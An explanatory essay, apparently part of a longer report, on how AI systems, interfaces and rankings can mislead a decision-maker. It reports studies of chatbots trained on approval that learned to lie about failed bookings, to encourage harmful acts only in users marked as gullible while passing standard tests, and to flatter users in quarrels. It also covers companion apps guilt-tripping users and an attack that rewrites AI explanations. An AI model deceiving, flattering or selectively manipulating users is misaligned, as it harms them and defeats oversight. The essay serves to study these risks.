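The result is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could only reward an argument for sounding good. The model in training was given a version cut so short that roughly 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, training raised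 accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen told them that leaving out the passage followed earlier work, in which human judges hadn't seen the whole text either.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, which would probably produce smaller effects. It is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the source of the ratings can't see the information needed to settle the question. In the experiment, the model learned to sound right, and it fooled readers even though they had the passage. A vendor is in much the same position as the model when an official rates its briefings without opening the annex.

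### Learning whom to mislead

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on users' approval can reward misleading them, and Carroll's earlier study with Williams showed how. The study trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, which resembled therapy, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they rewarded it for doing so.

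Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this problem. With 2% of users open to influence, the trained model scored no worse than it had before training. An inspector posing as a level-headed customer would also have found nothing wrong with the chatbot.

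The remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to discourage users from travelling instead, asking one whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

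The study involved no real people and used situations where the researchers expected trouble, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show that being in a small group doesn't make people safer if their ratings differ from other people's and something in the conversation identifies them as members.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

Evidence from real people is much stronger for flattery than for targeting. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still affirms their actions.

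The researchers first tested 11 models. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The paper's headline figure, "49% more often than humans", is also a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. A chart in The Decoder puts the 11 models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and voters said yes, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deception and forging a supervisor's signature.

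These rates leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side, so for the typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests counted. The Reddit comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because it uses posts that the voters had condemned. This sets the human rate at zero by design, though some individual readers must have taken the writer's side.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US measured how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

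| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The warmth of the wording made no detectable difference to these effects, and neither did whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a machine. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were affected more. Recognising the flattery may not help much. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect even people who see them for what they are. This fits the earlier finding that a warning banner changed people's view of a sycophantic system but not its influence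 on them.

People also preferred the flattering model. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, participants rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. Some of the effect may therefore come from leaving out things the user would need to consider, rather than from praise.

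The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Participants got either a flattering reply or one that didn't take their side, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who left more convinced they were right may have been right. The effect on repair was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, and it was measured by what people said they were willing to do. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, which could happen, but a single eight-turn conversation can't show whether it will.

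### Loops between people and systems

A single flattering reply may matter less than repeated adjustment between people and systems. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a feedback loop that doesn't depend on flattery. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and they leaned slightly towards sad. An AI system trained on their answers leaned further that way. New participants who saw the system's answers became more inclined to say sad, and their bias grew more than that of participants who saw other people's answers.

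Training a system for approval can also make a bias grow. If the official suspects that the sensors are unreliable and asks the system whether she is right, a sycophantic system will agree. She may take this as independent confirmation and ask a more leading question next time. Her high rating then goes into the training data and makes the system more likely to agree with the next official. Glickman and Sharot's experiment on judging faces didn't involve training for approval, so it can't show how strong this second loop is. Records of real conversations are a better place to look for it.

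### What real conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these distortions. There is severe potential for distorted belief when the system confirms a delusion, and for distorted action when a user hands it many decisions across different parts of life.

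A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the study's illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted belief.

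The rates vary widely by topic. Software made up about 40% of use, and under 1% of software conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. A decision about a water plant is technical, but a question such as "was I wrong to overrule the engineer?" is more like the relationship conversations.

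Sycophantic agreement was the most common way beliefs could become distorted, and outright invention was rare. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. A user would raise a suspicion, the system would confirm it, often in words like "CONFIRMED", and the user would build on the confirmation. Users seldom tested the belief against anything else. This looks much like the loop described above, though the grader had already picked out these conversations as worrying.

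The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the system had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

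Dependence is harder to establish. Among the conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, about a quarter involved people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals, and most of the others had only partial support. Reliance on the system may have displaced other support, or people who already lacked support may have turned to the system. The data don't link one conversation to another, so they can't show which explanation is right. Cheng's experiments don't resolve this, because the "dependence" in the paper's title is based largely on people's stated wish to use the model again.

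### How far to trust the rates

Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to do the grading. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human label. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of three of the four possible answers. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The differences between topics are more believable than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient would probably be so for both software and relationships. Claude's users also aren't typical of all chatbot users, and people who want agreement may choose a different system.

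A more basic objection is that the potential for harm isn't actual harm. People reasonably defer to doctors, and a tired parent who asks for a script for an awkward phone call may get what she needs. Agreement can also be accurate. Someone who blames herself for everything may be better off hearing that she did nothing wrong, and a critical reply would make her judgement worse. Sharma and colleagues say that for people in acute danger, immediate safety should come before concerns about autonomy.

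The evidence so far on whether support from AI helps people in the longer run is discouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a lasting benefit to well-being. Trials can miss small benefits, as well as large benefits to some people that don't show up in the average. But a developer can't assume that users are better off because they say they like the replies.

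The Anthropic study also examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Their ratings were well below average when they had acted against their own values, and many of them had said they regretted it. Developers can therefore use a thumbs-down to detect harms that users notice, but people who have come to believe something false usually don't realise it.

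### What developers have changed

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that it would test for sycophancy before future releases. Developers also now rely less on ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes artificial examples based on a written description of how the model should behave, though human feedback is still central.

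Anthropic's reward model seems to favour replies that take over the user's judgement somewhat less than users themselves do. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the system to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed how often the system did so. Training on raw thumbs-up ratings would probably give worse results, but a reward model that neither favours nor penalises such replies won't make them less common.

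It is unclear whether these changes have reduced sycophancy in use. Cheng's comparison of 11 models is independent of the companies, but it covers only one point in time and so can't show a trend. Among Anthropic's rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in the system. As models made fewer plain mistakes, people may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, leaving a larger share of troubled ones among those rated.

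Research on dependence is even scarcer. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on risks to users' thinking or mental health. They searched only titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some, but probably not hundreds. They also found that developers give these risks little attention in their technical documents, and suggest that companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

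Sharma and colleagues propose training on users' longer-term outcomes. The water authority's vendor could try a simple version by asking the official to rate each briefing after the laboratory results arrive. On the one bad morning in 200, she would mark down the draft that left out the sensor. The vendor would still need to give that one rating more weight than the other 199.

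## Interfaces that steer choices

The water official records her decision on a form, and whoever designed the form can influence that decision without changing a sensor reading or giving her an argument. Suppose "keep open" takes one click, while "close" requires a 200-word justification. On a busy morning, she is more likely to keep the plant open, even though the water is no cleaner.

The box may not be a dark pattern, since closing the plant cuts off 80,000 people and it may make sense to slow her down. But leaving contaminated water running could be worse, and she can do that without explaining why. If the designer only wanted her to think, both buttons would open the box.

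### What a form can change

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. People may keep it because doing so saves effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they don't notice that they have a choice. Friction is the extra clicks, screens or typing needed to choose an option, like the official's 200 words.

Other features steer her choice without requiring extra effort. A large green "keep open" button next to "close" in small grey type catches her eye first. A countdown hurries her, but it is informative only if the deadline is real. Confirmation wording can make one answer embarrassing, as when "close" leads to "Are you sure you want to leave 80,000 people without water?" and "keep open" leads to no question. It can also be confusing. If the screen says "Cancel the closure?" and the buttons say "Cancel" and "Continue", she may well press the wrong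 one.

An AI system may also display "97% confident" beside its recommendation. If the system is right in 97 of every 100 cases where it shows that figure, the number is evidence and a user should take it into account. If the vendor picked the figure because it looked good, or if the same green bar covers everything from 60% upwards, she has no good reason to rely on it. She can't tell from the screen whether the figure is reliable. Explanations raise the same problem, because an explanation may give her reasons she can check or may only make the answer look well supported.

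### How much a little effort matters

Economists often predict choices with a logit model, which is simple enough to work by hand. Each option gets a value, which here is its attractiveness minus the effort of choosing it. If option A has value a and option B has value b, the share of people who choose A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b), which equals 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When the two values are equal, each option gets 50%. Adding one unit of effort to B makes a − b = 1, which raises the share choosing A to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and leaves B with 27%. If "keep open" and "close" were otherwise equally attractive on 100 mornings, adding one unit of effort to "close" would prevent about 23 closures, with no change in the evidence.

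The size of a unit of effort depends on how much choices vary for reasons the model leaves out, so researchers have to estimate from people's behaviour how many units an obstacle adds, rather than counting clicks or minutes. The same obstacle also has less effect when people have a strong preference. If 98% of people would choose A, adding one unit of effort to A only lowers that share to about 95%.

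The model assumes that everyone sees both options, but some people don't. If three in ten never find B and the rest split evenly, B gets 35%, even if it is easy to choose once found. This may be why hiding options works so well. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to randomly vary the design of cookie banners people saw while browsing. In their preliminary draft, they report that hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and that purely visual changes had smaller effects. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a banner is manipulative.

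### Selling a data protection plan

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on dark patterns. The researchers offered US adults taking an online survey a data protection and identity theft plan, which the participants believed was real. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to decline had to go through further options and wording that made refusal sound careless. The aggressive version also made them wait through timed screens about identity theft before they could decline. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

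In slides for a California government hearing, Strahilevitz (2022) gave the acceptance rates two ways, because some people abandoned the survey partway through. The last column below shows the first set of rates converted into the units of the logit model.

| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | Shift from control, logit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | – |
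| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% | 1.8 |

The mild version was therefore about as strong as the unit of effort in the worked example. It changed fewer people's choices, 15 in 100 rather than 23, because most people didn't want the plan to begin with. If the control group shows how many people did want it, roughly three-quarters of those who accepted under the aggressive version would have declined on a neutral screen.

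The gap between 42% and 37% implies that about one person in eight quit the aggressive version. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the aggressive version made people angry, while the mild version didn't. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to prefer mild dark patterns, to which less educated participants were especially susceptible. Annoyed customers can leave, but the official can't close the tab and find another water authority, so an employer may never discover how bad its forms are.

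Each version in the first experiment combined several tricks, so the results can't show which ones were effective. A second experiment tested them separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction had the largest effects, while messages urging people to act now made no detectable difference to sales. Urgency may still affect decisions at work. A shopper can dismiss a fake deadline as a sales trick, but an official who has real deadlines will probably take a countdown seriously.

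### Do nudges work?

Dark patterns use many of the same tools as nudges, so the much larger literature on nudging might show how strong those tools are. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. After a correction, the average effect was to put the nudged group's mean 0.43 standard deviations above the control group's. By a common conversion, an effect of this size would turn an even split in the logit model into about 69/31.

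Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. If journals prefer significant results, the effects in the small studies they publish will be too large, and so will any average of them. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of this bias themselves. Maier and colleagues fitted many models of how journals might have filtered the results, gave more weight to the models that fitted best, and estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would turn an even split into 52/48, and an effect of 0.14 would turn it into about 56/44.

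Readers can easily take the reply's title to mean more than its analysis shows. The studies tested nudges as different as reminders, food labels and pre-ticked boxes, and their effects varied widely. An average near zero could therefore include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing. The corrected figure also depends on guesses about unpublished studies.

For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial that two large American nudge units had run, published or not, which avoided much of the guessing about unpublished results. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. Publication bias doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sets also covered different topics and techniques. A typical letter or reminder does seem to have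 an effect, though a small one.

Hardly any of those trials changed a default, so they provide little evidence about the nudge reputed to work best. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, was higher than for other nudges but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The better evidence for defaults comes from individual cases with effects too large for publication bias to explain easily. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it is hard to think of another change that would produce such a gap.

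The pension default had an effect of about 1.9 units on the logit scale, slightly larger than that of the aggressive dark patterns. The size of an effect therefore can't show whether a design is manipulative. The company told employees about the plan and made it easy to leave, and most of them probably benefited. But many also stayed at the low contribution rate the company had chosen, which was worse for anyone who would have chosen a higher one. Defaults most affect people who are undecided or keep putting the task off. An official who is sure the water is bad will untick "keep open", but the form ought to help the official who can't decide, and she may leave it ticked.

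### Dark patterns in chatbots

A chatbot has few buttons, so its interface is largely the text it writes. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tests chatbots for six kinds of behaviour it calls dark patterns. These include tactics to keep the user talking and "sneaking", which is quietly changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase it. The researchers put 660 prompts to 14 models and used language models to judge the replies. They found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

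These rates come from older models answering prompts written to bring out the behaviour, so they don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on how the behaviour is defined. The low figure for sycophancy is hard to reconcile with Cheng's finding that models endorse users' actions far more often than people do, unless the two tests measured different things.

Later benchmarks use longer exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues describe OpenDeception, which simulates conversations between AI agents, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse to carry out unethical persuasion. The researchers argue that no such test can measure whether manipulation succeeds, because success depends on a person changing their mind, and a simulated user may not react as a real person would.

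*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Roughly four in ten of the apps' replies added friction by trying to delay the user's departure, for example by making them feel guilty. When the researchers reproduced these tactics in experiments with people, participants stayed in the conversation up to 14 times longer by some measures, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

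A chatbot's goodbye is harder to inspect for manipulation than a button. An inspector can photograph a form with no "decline" option and expect other users to see the same form. A chatbot may write a different goodbye for each person, so the inspector needs a large sample of conversations and a rule for deciding which goodbyes are manipulative.

### Explanations that keep people trusting wrong answers

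An attacker can also exploit the wording around an AI system's answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who can't alter the question, the options or the system's answer, but can rewrite the explanation shown with the answer. The attacker might plant instructions in the material the system reads, tamper with its training, or intercept the text on its way to the screen. If the system wrongly recommends keeping the plant open, the attacker only has to stop the official from doubting the recommendation.

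The study measures success by a trust miscalibration gap. Participants rate their trust from 1 to 7, and for a given question and style of explanation

gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation.

The gap is zero if people trust both explanations equally, negative if they trust the adversarial one less, and positive if they trust it more.

The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon's crowdworking site. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, each with an answer and a short explanation supposedly from an AI system. Ten answers were right and had benign explanations, and 30 were wrong and had adversarial ones. A language model wrote the explanations to specifications that varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants then rated their trust and said what it was based on.

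The paper's main result is that people trusted the two kinds of explanation almost equally, at 4.53 for adversarial and 4.59 for benign on a seven-point scale. But those averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. When people relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Someone who spots a mistake is likely to say she relied on her own knowledge, so looking only at ratings based on the explanation leaves out many of the people who noticed. The overall drop of 0.37 points is still worrying, because it is a weak response to a wrong answer.

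A second problem is that wrong answers and adversarial explanations always came together, so the overall gap can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the error. Comparing styles gives a better idea of the wording's effect. Citations and statistics generally earned more trust than a bare rationale, and a neutral tone did better than flattery or sympathy in most subjects. The style with the largest gap, 0.91, combined step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations work best when they resemble expert advice. That seems plausible, but they compared many combinations, each with few ratings, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

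Difficulty made a clearer difference. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. The subject mattered as well:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
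| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The questions in each subject may have differed in other ways, but a water plant ranks higher in this table than an official would like.

Susceptibility also varied with age and education. Trust fell by only 0.14 points for wrong answers among people aged 18 to 24, compared with about half a point or more in every older group. It fell by 0.19 among people with some college education and 0.26 among those whose education ended with high school, but by 0.56 to 0.59 among those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Age and education are probably confounded, since the researchers recruited partly at a university, where many of the youngest participants would not yet have finished a degree. Only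 five people were 65 or over and only seven had a doctorate or professional degree, which is too few to support firm conclusions about those groups.

The study also lists people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but its own measure suggests the opposite. Their trust fell by 1.17 points for wrong answers, the largest fall of any initial-trust group. They still trusted those answers more than other people did, at 4.61, because they started so high. That makes them vulnerable if the danger is trusting wrong answers too much in absolute terms, but not if it is failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the official, the absolute level matters, since she acts once her trust passes some threshold. But the study didn't ask anyone to act, and the ratings had no consequences.

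The study's participants weren't professionals judging cases in their own field, and professionals may do better. But average trust fell only slightly over the session even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and a real attacker would corrupt far fewer answers. Fan and colleagues suggest checking every figure and citation in an explanation against a database and marking the ones that fail. They haven't tested this check, which would catch an invented engineering manual but not a real one cited for something irrelevant.

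### EU rules on interface design

Since February 2024, Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has prohibited some dark patterns. Online platforms may not design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule covers only services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and it exempts small companies. It also leaves out practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, so a shop's fake countdown or a misleading request for personal data will often fall under those laws instead.

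The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive and, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), would apply to every business that deals with consumers. Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), an annex would list 52 practices that are always unfair, including ten dark patterns. The list includes fake claims of scarcity, pre-ticked extras and wording that shames people for declining. An authority wouldn't have to show that a listed practice was likely to influence consumers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection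 Law* (2026), so it could avoid the argument over effect sizes.

Some provisions would apply to chatbots. Article 17 would let adults switch off certain features that encourage prolonged use, including ones that simulate personal relationships, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). Minors wouldn't have those features. A business that uses an AI agent to conclude contracts would have to ask consumers, when they first use it, whether they want to confirm every contract or only some. A companion proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

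As of early December 2026, none of this is law. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 4 December, says the proposal still has to go through the EU's legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the member states can change it. The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk reported in *Abo-Fallen, versteckte Influencer-Werbung, In-Game-Käufe* (2026) that the act might not enter into force until 2029.

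Even then, the new ban would protect people as consumers, not as employees. It wouldn't cover a vendor that sells the water authority a form with "keep open" already ticked, because the buyer is an organisation. The AI Act's ban on manipulation might cover it, if an AI system produced the form and the other conditions were met. Otherwise the authority would have to set its own rules for the form when it buys the system.

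## Selecting, ordering and summarising what the decision-maker sees

Before the official gets to the form, she reads whatever the briefing system has picked out. That material can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true, because she can't see what the system left out.

### Twelve reports about the water

Suppose there are twelve reports on the plant. Six are favourable, and each of these is twice as likely to turn up if the water is clean as if it is contaminated. The other six are unfavourable, and for them it is the other way round. The reports are independent, which means that once you know the state of the water, the result of one report doesn't help you predict another. The official starts with even odds. Each favourable report doubles the odds that the water is clean and each unfavourable one halves them, so all twelve together give

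2^6 / 2^6 = 1,

or a 50% chance that the water is clean.

Suppose a filter passes on all six favourable reports but only two of the unfavourable ones. Her odds become 2^6 / 2^2 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. She has mistakenly treated the eight reports as if they would have reached her whatever they contained, even though each report is accurate and her arithmetic is correct.

To correct this, she needs to know how the filter works and how many reports it removed. If it only ever removes unfavourable reports, she can halve the odds once for each missing report, without reading any of them:

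| Unfavourable reports missing | Odds that the water is clean | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If she knows that the filter favours good news but not how many reports are missing, she should be less confident than 94%, though she can't tell how much less. Knowing only how many are missing doesn't help either, because if four reports had gone missing by accident, the right odds would still be 16 to 1. Real reports also differ in strength, so one missing laboratory result might outweigh everything else.

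A contractor could create such a filter on purpose, and training on officials' ratings could create one by accident.

### One source counted three times

The official can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose she starts with even odds that the plant should stay open, then reads three briefings in favour, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the briefings are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three rely on the same sensor log, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

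The two mistakes multiply. If three briefings each summarise the same eight filtered reports, and she treats each briefing as separate evidence worth 16 to 1, she ends up with odds of 4,096 to 1, when the full set of reports supports even odds.

Getting briefings from three different AI systems protects her if one of them misreads the log, but not if the log itself is wrong. Some of the evidence below also suggests that systems from different companies may leave out the same things.

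### Search rankings

A search engine ranks far more pages than anyone will read. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. In the first three, participants searched for information about the Australian politicians Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. All of them had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Across the five experiments, biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more.

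That figure is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured side, so a 20% shift in an evenly split group moves it from 50–50 to 60–40.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the experiment on subjects other than elections, using data from 2016 on 1,137 people who said they had no strong views. The before and after columns are calculated from the study's participant counts.

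| Topic | Chose the favoured view before | After | Reported shift | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI useful or dangerous? | 50% | 63% | 25.0% | 38% |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 48% | 62% | 30.9% | 50% |
| Are people born gay or do they choose it? | 54% | 63% | 17.8% | 29% |

Epstein led both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. Epstein and Li list 15 studies as full or partial replications of the effect, but eight of them are Epstein's own, and another found no effect of ranking in its main test. That study, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), showed 364 people with mild opinions ten search results on a topic such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side, and only their order varied. Opinions changed by about as much whether the two sides were mixed or one side had all the top places.

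The main test measured how far people moved but not in which direction, which was a change from the researchers' registered plan. It could therefore have missed people moving towards whichever side came first. In a later, exploratory analysis that included direction, people moved about a third of a point towards the favoured side on average with the most lopsided order, and hardly moved towards it with the least lopsided order.

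The order of the results probably changed people's opinions by changing which pages they opened. Participants opened just over two of the ten results on average, mostly near the top. When the most lopsided order put supporting pages first, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive, compared with 32% when it put opposing pages first. People who opened a larger share of supportive pages tended to move further towards support (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, the order made no detectable difference to their opinions.

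These groups are small, but the results suggest that a ranking works much like the filter in the example. People rarely open the lower-ranked pages, but they don't seem to discount the ones they read. If so, the official would gain more from opening a few results near the bottom than from being suspicious of the list. Epstein and Li report that in an earlier experiment with over 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised the bias moved further towards the favoured side than everyone else. But Draws and colleagues cite a study in which an alert about biased rankings reduced the effect, and the people who saw the alert looked at more results.

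All these participants were members of the public without settled opinions, and most of the questions had no agreed answer. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites research on questions with agreed answers. People were less likely to answer correctly when the search results were skewed towards wrong information, and more likely to when they were skewed towards right information. An official searching for guidance on cloudy water is in a similar position, although she should know more about water than the participants knew about their questions.

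### Summaries in place of a list

Many readers stop at the AI summary above the search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that, when a results page had a summary, they clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Some of this difference may reflect the kinds of question that produce summaries, because quick factual questions often need no further reading.

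In a preregistered experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to turn an even split into roughly 60/40. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had effects on these that were small enough to be due to chance. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle made a slight difference to attitudes and none to intentions or policy support, so a summary's content seems to matter more than its prominence.

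Citations can make matters worse. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Readers may assume that someone has checked the links, but if the 1% figure is typical, hardly anyone does.

### What summaries leave out

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries that the AI tools in three web browsers had written of American news articles. The articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. They neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%, often because the tool had added background or worded something loosely. The articles supported 88.3% of sentences in Microsoft Edge's summaries and 76.6% in Google Chrome's.

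This measures whether the sentences in a summary are right. A summary that left out the most important fact in an article could still score 100%.

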